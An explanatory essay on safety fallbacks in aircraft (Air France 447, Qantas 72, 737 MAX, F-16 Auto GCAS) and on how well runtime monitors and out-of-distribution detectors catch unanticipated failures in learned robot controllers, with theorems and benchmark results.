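On 1 June 2009, this logic worked as designed on an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people on board died. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's *Pitot probes*, tubes that measure air pressure to determine airspeed. The speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers rejected the false readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a form of alternate 2 without stall protection. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested.

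| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A copilot takes manual control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 97 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

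All three speed displays were correct again about a minute after the original fault. By then the crew had climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed, and the wing had stalled. In cruise at that height, the angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the value that sets off the stall warning. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling a loss of airspeed there.

The cockpit displays showed that the autopilot had disconnected and the control law had changed, but no message identified the cause, which was that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The guidance bars disappeared and returned several times, at one point indicating a climb. The pilot may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled wing for a sign of excessive speed. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss the stall warning as spurious, so it expected that other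 crews might do the same.

The stall warning then became misleading. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the sensors need enough airflow to work, and the warning stops. The designers chose this rule mainly to prevent false alarms. But the aircraft was falling nose-up at an angle of attack above 40°, which pushed the measured speeds below 60 knots and stopped the warning in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he apparently reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. The BEA thinks it was doubtless already too late to recover by the time the captain had to interpret these signals.

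BEA more broadly criticises the designers of the fallback for assuming that a crew would steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. Surprise made all three steps fail at once, which BEA describes as a "common failure mode" of the safety model. On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

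### Qantas 72

Eight months before the Air France crash, the opposite error occurred on another A330, when the computers accepted false data and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to a 1.2-second gap in the logic that checked the data.

The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors. Taking the middle reading would have been the usual choice, but two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, those two could both be wrong and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, and applied these checks:

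- If either reading strayed too far from the middle of the three, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its source for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing the sensors again.

A single false spike was harmless, as was a lasting error, but two spikes passed every check if the first lasted less than a second and the next was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out.

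On 7 October 2008, a faulty air-data unit produced this pattern during a flight from Singapore to Perth. The computers averaged the true angle of attack (2.3°) with the false reading (50.6°) and responded to the result, about 26°, as if the aircraft were about to stall. The stall protection commanded 4° of nose-down elevator, and a separate function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°. The captain pulled back at once, but for about 1.8 seconds his stick had no effect. The sudden drop threw people without seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

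Redundant computers did not help, because they shared the flawed algorithm. Each primary computer has two channels that check each other, with software written by different teams from the same specification. The channels disagreed during the dive, but only because they had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments. Control of the elevators passed to another computer that processed the data in the same way, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again. This time the resulting faults switched the aircraft to alternate law, which made it safer by removing the stall protection and limiting the nose-down command to 6°.

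Airbus had considered that a false high angle of attack could push the nose down, but its engineers had not found the flaw that let this happen. They had introduced it while correcting another problem found in flight tests. The air-data fault was also new to its manufacturer, and had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation by April 2010. The ATSB concluded that the engineers could probably have found the flaw, without knowing what might cause the spikes, by systematically testing every type of input, especially at the transitions between the algorithm's modes.

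The accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours, a rate that met the certification rules for an event of this severity. Airbus gave crews a new procedure while it redesigned the algorithm. When another Qantas A330 had the same air-data fault in December 2008, its crew switched off the faulty unit after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down.

### A single sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

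The original 737 MAX had a weaker safeguard than the A330. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree substantially. It also limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act. With only two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong, so they have to disable the function. A third sensor usually allows them to keep it running.

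### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

A protection that takes control from a pilot can cause an accident, as the Qantas flight and the 737 MAX show. The designers of the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) dealt with this risk by ranking their requirements. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists them in order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
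2. *Do not interfere.* It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, and act only when needed to prevent a collision.
3. *Prevent collisions.* It must steer the aircraft away from the ground automatically.

Preventing collisions comes last because of problems with earlier systems. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 had received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate. The warnings often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. A warning was also useless to a pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

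Auto GCAS continually calculates the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at 5 g. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes over, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. This is close to the Simplex test of whether a trusted backup can still succeed.

Suppose an F-16 dives at 45° and 200 m/s with its wings level. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, and the remaining 4 g bends the flight path into a curve with a radius of

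200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m

The aircraft loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 300 m before it levels out. It descends 70 m in the half second before the pull-up, so a system that acts half a second before the last possible moment has to start the recovery about 370 m above the ground. In a 20° dive at the same speed, 100 m is enough, so an alarm at a fixed height of 370 m would go off needlessly in many shallow dives.

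Test pilots flew towards the ground at many angles to find out how late the system had to act to avoid interfering with them. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which was too late for a pilot to recover alone but early enough for the computer. In 103 test flights, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

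Airman Magazine credited the system with saving four pilots by May 2016. Later, undated counts are 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. These totals don't give a detection rate because they omit any crashes the system failed to prevent.

Auto GCAS responds the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target. But it needs a correct position, a correct map and an aircraft that can still pull 5 g, so it would fail if an obstacle were missing from the map or the wing were damaged.

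### Learned controllers in the air

Learned controllers have already flown a fighter with a human pilot as the final safeguard. In December 2022, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 of the US Air Force, for more than 17 hours. In September 2023, an agent flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over at any time but did not have to during the dogfights. The agents' flying was encouraging, but a few planned flights provide little evidence about rare failures.

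Several of the aircraft designs would suit a learned robot policy. The illustrative four-legged robot could slow down in stages instead of going straight from full speed to a crouch. If its camera failed, it could switch to a slow gait that needs only joint and tilt sensors, and crouch only if those failed too. It could cross-check its speed using the camera, legs and accelerometer, and reject any change too fast to be physically possible. Its designers could also limit the force of automatic corrections. Airbus took a similar precaution near the ground, where the stall protection acts only after two seconds of high readings. False spikes like those on the Qantas flight could not trigger the protection there, because the computers reject any source that stays wrong for more than one second.

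The triggers are harder to transfer to robots. An Airbus switches to a degraded control law when a listed component fails or sensor readings conflict. An icy floor does not break any component and may not make the readings conflict, so the robot would stay in its equivalent of normal law until it slipped.

An aircraft's limits are also unusually easy to state. A few measured quantities describe most of the envelope, and engineers can establish the stalling angle from well-understood physics and flight tests. Engineers have no comparable number for when a robot arm is about to fold a towel badly. A fixed limit on speed or force can prevent some kinds of harm, but it doesn't show whether the arm is doing its task.

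The lower control laws rely on a trained pilot to take over. The 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning were not enough for the Air France crew. The robot on ice left its recoverable set after 0.4 seconds, too soon for any person to take over, so its last fallback has to be another automatic controller.

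## Whether a monitor can detect a failure nobody anticipated

Novelty detection is attractive for robots because, unlike the triggers for an Airbus's degraded control laws, it needs no list of faults. Xu and colleagues chose it because the failures of learned policies are diverse and hard to predict. The reasoning behind this approach has three premises:

1. An unforeseen failure has a cause that was absent from training.
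2. That cause changes the sensor readings before harm occurs.
3. The detector's score responds to any such change.

If all three hold, the detector catches failures that nobody listed. Each premise holds for many failures, but none holds for all of them.

### Failures in familiar conditions

A learned model can fail even on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues used an image classifier that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training photographs. In Agia's box-closing task, the policy failed in 9% of runs with boxes of familiar sizes. A detector that compared the policy's image features with those from successful runs caught only a quarter of these failures. Versions that used two general-purpose image networks caught them all, but took more than twice as long as the check for inconsistent plans. That check misses policies that are confidently and consistently wrong.

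Every failure is new in some way, because no two situations are exactly alike. For the same reason, a detector that treated every difference as novel would raise an alarm on every run. Guérin and colleagues cite evidence that even ordinary test images nearly always lie outside the range spanned by the training images. A looser definition of novelty needs a cut-off, and there may be no natural place for one. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, and somebody has to decide which of these steps counts as unfamiliar.

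### Situations with nearly the same sensor readings

Suppose the example four-legged robot approaches a floor that is either dry or covered in thin, clear ice. A full-speed step is safe on the dry floor and unsafe on the ice. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study a gate that admits or rejects each action a policy proposes. They prove that for any two situations like these,

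α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the risk that the gate admits an unsafe action on the ice, and β, the loss of usefulness, is the chance that it rejects the full-speed step on the dry floor. The distinguishability δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of sensor data in the two situations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the gate admits the step on 90% of dry floors. By the definition of δ, the probability of any decision based on the sensor data differs by at most 0.1 between dry and icy floors. The gate therefore admits the step on at least 80% of icy floors, however it processes the data. The same limit applies to an alarm, whose detection rate on ice is at most its false alarm rate on dry floors plus δ. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the alarm detects the ice at most 20% of the time.

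More readings can help. Suppose the ice shifts each reading by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, which makes δ about 0.1 for one reading. If the noise is independent and the robot takes 50 readings a second, the limits are:

| Readings | δ | Lowest possible risk at 90% usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 25 (half a second) | 0.47 | 43% |
| 100 (two seconds) | 0.79 | 11% |

If the ice does not affect the readings at all, waiting does not help. The robot can probe the floor, for instance by pressing a foot sideways, but the same limit applies to the readings from even the best probe.

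Wan and colleagues stress that a robot can be safe without resolving the ambiguity. Its designers can keep it away from places where ice might form, or the gate can admit only actions that are safe on both floors. If no such action exists, a fallback that engineers have separately shown to be safe can take over. But designers can guarantee these measures only against dangers they have considered. A gate whose model does not include ice does not check whether actions are safe on ice. Walking slowly would also help against some dangers the designers have not considered, but without a guarantee.

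### Retrying rejected actions

Even when the sensor data are informative, a gate's measured error rate can be misleading. Suppose every action available to the robot is unsafe, and the gate wrongly admits each one with a probability of 5%. If the policy keeps proposing actions until one passes, the chance that an unsafe action gets through in ten independent tries is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After 50 tries it is 92%. A planner that samples many plans and carries out the first one to pass has the same problem, even if it is not designed to defeat the gate.

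How much risk retrying adds depends on how the errors are related. It adds none if one bad sensor reading causes all of them, but if the errors never coincide, the risk reaches 50% after ten tries.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to bound the chance that the *set* of admitted actions contains an unsafe one. One way is to estimate a range of states that contains the true state with high probability, then use a fixed calculation to admit only actions that are safe throughout that range. Further tries then add no risk, because the gate can err only if the true state lies outside the range. That high probability must apply to all the state's quantities together. With a separate 95% range for each of 13 quantities and independent errors, all 13 ranges are right only 51% of the time. The gate must also check actions even when the policy reports high confidence, because the policy can be confident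 and wrong.

### What normal data can teach a detector

A detector trained only on normal data has to infer where normal conditions end. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) gives conditions under which this is possible. Detection is *learnable* if some training method approaches the best achievable error as normal data accumulate, whichever permitted kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) data later appears. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis. If OOD data can be anything, detection is not learnable, because normal and OOD data may overlap. Even without overlap, it is not learnable for standard neural networks when the number of possible inputs is infinite. The paper concludes that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

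Suppose a robot has recorded friction coefficients of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70 in normal use and now measures 0.62. The developers cannot tell from these records whether 0.62 is a normal value that has not come up before or a sign of something foreign. If they know that foreign values always differ from normal ones by more than 0.1, the detector can safely accept anything within 0.1 of a recorded value, including 0.62. With enough records, it will accept nearly all normal values and no foreign ones.

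*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection is learnable with such a gap, or when the data are spread smoothly enough. It also proves that lack of overlap alone is not enough, however much normal data developers collect.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that a detector will catch every possible change, but a detector may still work well on a particular robot. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data often have helpful properties. A detector that relies on one such property, a gap between normal and foreign data, assumes that failures nobody has seen will also produce that gap, but some failures, such as a slowly wearing gear, do not.

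### Foreign data with a high likelihood

A density estimate flags whatever is improbable, but it can still miss a failure nobody anticipated. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that the likelihoods from such models cannot by themselves identify data like the training set. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. This happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. Such a model might therefore assign a higher likelihood to a plain grey image from a faulty camera than to an image from a working one.

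*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to the fact that data can have a high density without being typical. Suppose a robot has 100 independent sensor readings, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest when all 100 readings are exactly 0. But the sum of their squares is normally about 100 and falls below 70 only about 1% of the time, so 100 zeros probably mean that the sensors have failed. The density score of Xu and colleagues is also a sum of squares, so it would be at its lowest for an observation that their network turned into zeros. Nalisnick and colleagues instead flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low, which detected the foreign data in several of the known hard cases.

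Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density estimate would not remove the difficulty, because density depends on how engineers express the data. Suppose a robot's normal speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s, so every speed has the same density. Its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. If engineers record stopping distance instead, the density at the distance for 0.2 m/s is ten times the density at the distance for 2 m/s. A monitor that flags low density could then raise alarms during fast walking, although the robot's behaviour has not changed.

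### Choosing features is a form of anticipation

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, or whether the model is unsure which label to choose, rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When Li and colleagues tested such a network on images of dogs, detection by Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

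Even if the network has learned useful features, the detector has to use the right ones. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues had to use the foreign images to find those features, and the best choice for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others. Larger networks with more training data did better but still made substantial errors. More normal data can even weaken a detector based on epistemic uncertainty, because that uncertainty shrinks as data accumulates, whether or not foreign inputs exist.

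A monitor that checks chosen image properties can detect a failure its engineers did not list, but only if those properties reveal it. One monitor in the runway-spotting system of Dario and colleagues checks four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejected every image with a medium out-of-focus blur. With a medium frosted blur, it rejected 19% of images and caught only 16% of the network's errors, slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

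### Detecting only changes that affect the task

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that a robot does not need to notice every change. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count conditions as OOD only if the policy performs worse in them on average than in training. They first train a policy with a statistical bound on how badly it performs on average, measured, for example, by its failure rate. The robot then measures its performance after each run, and the detector raises an alarm if the results are too bad to be consistent with the bound.

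Suppose the bound on the failure rate is 10% and the robot fails in three of its first five runs at a new site. If the bound still held there, the chance of a result at least this bad would be no more than 0.9%. The detector needs no features or list of causes, and a harmless change of wall colour cannot trigger it. Farid and colleagues can bound both its false alarms and its missed detections. In their tests, it detected harmful changes within a handful of runs for a drone in wind and an arm grasping unfamiliar objects.

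This largely answers the objection about features, but the detector judges a series of runs and cannot prevent the first failure. It can score a run by how close it came to failure, such as a drone's distance from an obstacle, so it doesn't need a crash as evidence. It still raises no alarm for failures that occur at their usual rate in familiar conditions.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* pursues a similar aim within a single run. It measures novelty in the policy's own image features, on the grounds that these indicate failure better than raw images do, but the detector then misses any novelty those features don't capture.

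### Combining different scores

Another reply is that several imperfect monitors can cover one another's gaps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as only one part of runtime monitoring, which should also cover things like data flow, the model's response time and the system as a whole.

Dario and colleagues combined three kinds of monitor and tested them on 2,212 simulated landing images. The network got 20% of the images wrong. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

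| What the monitor checks | Images rejected | Network errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and angle | 21% | 23% |
| Four image properties | 19% | 20% |
| Features inside the network | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, which supports combining them. But rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so much of the gain came from rejecting more images. Only the monitor of the network's features did clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

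Li and colleagues found that adding a feature score to an uncertainty score helped some models on one set of out-of-distribution images but gave no clear advantage on others. If a change leaves the features the same, neither score detects it.

### Checking outcomes instead of causes

The strongest reply is to monitor the failure itself. A robot can fall because of ice, a loose rug or a child pulling on its leg, but it tilts in every case. A tilt check therefore doesn't need a list of causes or a model of normal conditions. Suppose the example robot raises an alarm if its body tilts by more than 25°, if something pushes on it with more than 150 N, or if it moves less than 10 cm in three seconds while trying to walk.

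| Unforeseen event | Check that raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| A foot slides on ice | Tilt |
| The robot runs into a glass door | Contact force |
| A cable snags on a leg | Lack of progress |
| The payload leaks oil onto a staircase | None |

These checks work because the readings must change as the failure develops. In the terms of Wan and colleagues' theorem, δ may be close to 0 when the foot first touches the ice, but it approaches 1 as the body tips over. But the alarm may come too late for the robot to recover.

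Lack of progress is harder to measure when the task is more complex than walking. Agia's video check gives a vision-language model a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, but no examples of failure. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was given a single image, it flagged every run in the box-closing task, including the successes. With video, it caught 77% of failures and raised no alarm on 91% of successes. Newer models may do better, but they still depend on the task description. If the description mentions only getting the parcel to the top of the stairs, a robot that leaves oil on every step could still pass the check.

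## Testing detectors on kinds of disturbance held out from their design

Developers cannot test a detector on a failure nobody has thought of, but they can approximate that test by withholding some perturbation families (kinds of disturbance, such as a stuck motor or delayed observations) while they design the detector. They fit it to normal runs and may tune it on a few other families. They then fix its threshold and score it on the families they withheld.

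Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, showed how much testing on a held-out kind of outlier can change an image detector's measured accuracy. They trained a network to tell one collection of images from another, and it was nearly perfect on images from those two collections. When the unfamiliar images came from a third collection, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors with fewer adjustable parts, such as a single threshold on a classifier's confidence, could not fit the tuning outliers as closely and generally lost less accuracy. The best method still averaged below 80%.

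### Severities, parameters and families

The difficulty of such a test depends on what the developers keep aside. For the example four-legged robot, they have at least three options.

| Held out | Used in design | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A severity | A knee motor at 80% and 60% of its torque | The same motor at 30% |
| A parameter | A weak motor in any of three knees | A weak motor in the fourth knee |
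| A whole family | Weak motors and delayed observations | Ice |

Only ice is a new kind of problem for the detector.

*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani et al., 2026) held out both a parameter, which joint fails, and whole families of faults, though it measured recovery, not detection. The system leaves a robot arm's vision-language-action policy unchanged and adds small corrections when a joint stops responding properly. It learned from simulated faults in which one of four joints locked. The tests used a joint that had never failed in training, with a lock and with five other faults. CAPABLE applies one shared network to each joint, while the comparison system is a network of the same size that reads the recent motion of all joints together.

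| Fault in the new joint | Success without correction | Comparison system | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, as in training | 24.8% | 41.9% | 59.3% |
| Lock that starts partway through | 50.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
| Extra damping | 45.8% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| Extra friction | 40.6% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| Partial loss of motor strength | 44.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Restricted range of movement | 32.7% | 54.7% | 48.2% |

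CAPABLE had a 17-point lead on the held-out joint but lost it on two of the five other faults, so holding out only a joint would have made the lead look general. Both systems still did much better than no correction. A lock that starts partway through is also close to the fault used in training, so it is a weak example of a new family. Khoshnazar and colleagues chose the severities in pilot runs on other joints, so they already knew the new faults even though the network had not been trained on them.

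Some studies hold out tasks instead of kinds of disturbance. *ActProbe* (2026) reports a 9% lead in AUROC for early failure detection on tasks absent from training. This tests whether a detector works on new tasks, but the robot may still fail at those tasks in the usual ways.

### Nine disturbances on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, tests eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. It fits every detector only to the same 30 normal runs, so all nine disturbances are new to the detectors. It tests each disturbance in 20 runs of up to 500 steps, with the disturbance starting at step 166.

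For each disturbance, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and that detector's average alarm delay. A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the longest possible. "Window statistics" are averages, slopes and similar measures over recent steps. The "dynamics ensemble" makes many predictions of the next state and uses the smallest error as its score.

| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
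|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0 |
| Delayed observations | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck engine command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45 |
| Exaggerated motion | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 297 |
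| Motion exaggerated more and more | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 326 |
| Motion exaggerated only when the main engine fires | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 334 |

No detector performed best on every disturbance, so a developer who does not know which disturbance will occur cannot pick the best detector in advance. The dynamics ensemble had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the slowest alarms, at 272 of 334 steps on average. Its alarm threshold was the highest error in held-out normal data, and many abnormal scores stayed below that threshold despite exceeding normal scores from the same steps. For exaggerated motion, window statistics had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly lower than the ensemble's, but raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

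The last row shows the worst result. The ensemble never raised an alarm, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps would also have flagged 88% of normal ones. The cumulative sum was quickest to fire on this fault, after 146 steps on average. But its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms were probably not a response to the fault.

The four nearly perfect results should be read with some caution. For these disturbances and for delayed observations, the developers edited recordings of normal runs, so the policy never acted on the corrupted readings. On a real robot, a policy that receives noisy readings changes its behaviour, which could make the fault easier or harder to detect. The other four disturbances acted on the lander while it was flying.

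Because the detectors were fitted on normal data alone, the benchmark also does not show whether tuning a detector on some disturbances would help it with the others or, as in the image experiment, make it specialise. The developers knew the disturbances when they chose the detectors. They included the cumulative sum partly because it should suit faults that grow gradually, but it did not perform best even on those.

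### Separating the fault from elapsed time

A lander moves differently near the ground than high up, even when nothing is wrong. If every disturbance starts at step 166, a detector can therefore score well just by responding to how far the run has progressed. A detector that only outputs the step number would have an AUROC of 1, because every step after the disturbance starts has a higher number than every step before it.

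*OOD-RL-Bench* controls for this by comparing each abnormal score with scores from the same steps of an undisturbed run with the same random seed. The step counter then gives identical scores in both runs, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

The average AUROC of one real detector, which measures how quickly the lander's path diverges from similar normal paths, fell almost as far, from 0.901 to 0.539. On undisturbed runs, it had separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812, so it had mostly been tracking elapsed time. The dynamics ensemble dropped only from 0.935 to 0.874. The control corrects only the benchmark's scores, so on a robot the same drift could still cause false alarms late in a run.

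### How leading detectors fared on the next benchmark

Danesh and Fern built a larger benchmark in 2021, with seven simulated tasks, four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity. They started each disturbance at a random time, which weakens the effect of elapsed time but does not remove it, because late steps are still abnormal more often than early ones. They also avoided disturbances that made the policy fail almost at once, because a crash is trivial to detect.

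Averaged over the four prediction models, AUROC ranged across tasks from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The best settings depended on the disturbance. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect a slowly drifting sensor but made it harder to detect one that had shut down.

The alarms took about five to seven steps on average to fire, but these short delays are weak evidence of quick detection because false alarms were common. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the models flagged about 18% of normal steps and took six to seven steps to react to a disturbance. An alarm that fired at random on 18% of steps would take five to six steps on average. This comparison is rough because false alarms tend to cluster.

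In 2023, the dynamics ensemble of Haider and colleagues tied with the best of these detectors on the 2021 disturbances and beat it on nearly all of a new set. A year later, Nasvytis and colleagues introduced time-correlated disturbances, in which each error resembles a previous one. Despite its success on both earlier sets, the ensemble's average AUROC fell to 0.51 on a pure noise signal, 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the motion. This was in effect a held-out family test, because the ensemble's designers had finished it before anyone tried it on this family.

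DEXTER, the detector from Nasvytis and colleagues, had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 settings with time-correlated noise. This test is less independent because the same team designed the detector and the disturbances, and DEXTER's statistics include the correlations over time that define the new family of disturbances. On severe faults of the older kinds in the cart task, DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 for the ensemble.

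*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) then replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per sensor with two: the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the rest. It matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 settings with time-correlated noise. With severe faults in a simulated arm, it scored 0.65 to 0.72, while the ensemble reached at least 0.95 on four of the five. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned the similarity measure on 100 validation episodes, so the comparison counts as held out only if those episodes contained none of the test disturbances.

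They take the strong performance of just two statistics as a sign that different anomalies affect a robot's readings in similar ways. They also ask whether the detector can tell kinds of noise apart or only detects that noise has appeared. If different disturbances do affect the readings similarly, a benchmark with many of them may contain only a few distinct tests.

### How many families a test needs

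The number of disturbance families in a test limits what developers can learn about detecting new families, however many episodes they run. A thousand more episodes with a stuck engine would show more precisely how well the detector catches stuck engines, but wouldn't show whether it can catch a loose rug.

Suppose a detector misses a share m of all the families that a robot could meet. If the testers draw n families at random, the chance that the detector catches all of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. After a perfect result, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

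m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With nine families, this gives 28%. Treating the 180 episodes in *OOD-RL-Bench* as 180 independent families would give 1.7%, which is far too optimistic.

| Families tested, all caught | Highest plausible share of families missed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The row for seven may be the relevant one, because the benchmark groups three of the nine kinds of disturbance, all exaggerated motion, into a single family. No detector came close to a perfect result. If delayed observations and the engine-dependent fault count as misses, even using the best detector for each disturbance would have missed two of the nine. The miss rate could then plausibly be as high as 55%.

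All these limits assume that disturbance families are drawn at random. No complete list of families exists to draw from, so designers choose disturbances they can think of and simulate, and decide how strong to make them. For exaggerated motion, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.608 when each change of state was 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when it was 2.2 times as large. The main results match the larger setting. Other choices make a test harder, such as Danesh and Fern's exclusion of immediate crashes. These choices could therefore make estimates of detector performance too high or too low, and the formula cannot correct for this bias.

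The calculation also gives every family the same weight. If wet floors cause most of a robot's falls, a detector that misses only wet floors has a low miss rate by family but misses most of the falls.

Developers could reasonably base their confidence in a detector on an understanding of why it works, and not on counting alone. Khoshnazar and colleagues explain that damping, friction and late locks all make a joint move less than commanded, as the locks in training did, whereas a loss of motor strength is a matter of degree and a restricted range matters only in some positions. If this explanation is right, CAPABLE should also cope with other faults that suppress motion, including some that nobody has listed. But they offered it after seeing the results, so it needs a test on further faults, with the predictions written down first.

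### Hidden tests by outsiders

The most thorough attempt at a blind test was made in SAIL-ON, a program of the US defence research agency DARPA. Separate teams built agents to play Monopoly, and an independent evaluator changed the game partway through. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of about 45 to 50 changes. The evaluator kept the program that generated them secret, but occasionally released small sets of changes it had already used so the teams could learn from them.

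*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how well one agent detected changes to a game. Each trial lasted 100 games, and an alarm before the change counted as a miss. Some changes altered a property of something in the game, some added a new class of thing, and some altered how the game was represented to the agent.

| Hidden change | Trials in which the agent detected it | Games won |
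|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Property, easy | 90% | 70% |
| Property, hard | 75% | 62% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 29% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% |

The agent's win rate did not follow its detection rate, which a test that scored only detection would not have shown. The agent missed most of the hard changes in representation, yet won more games than when nothing had changed. With hard new classes, it detected 48% of changes, against 24% for the best competitor, but won 29% of games, against a best competing win rate of 43%.

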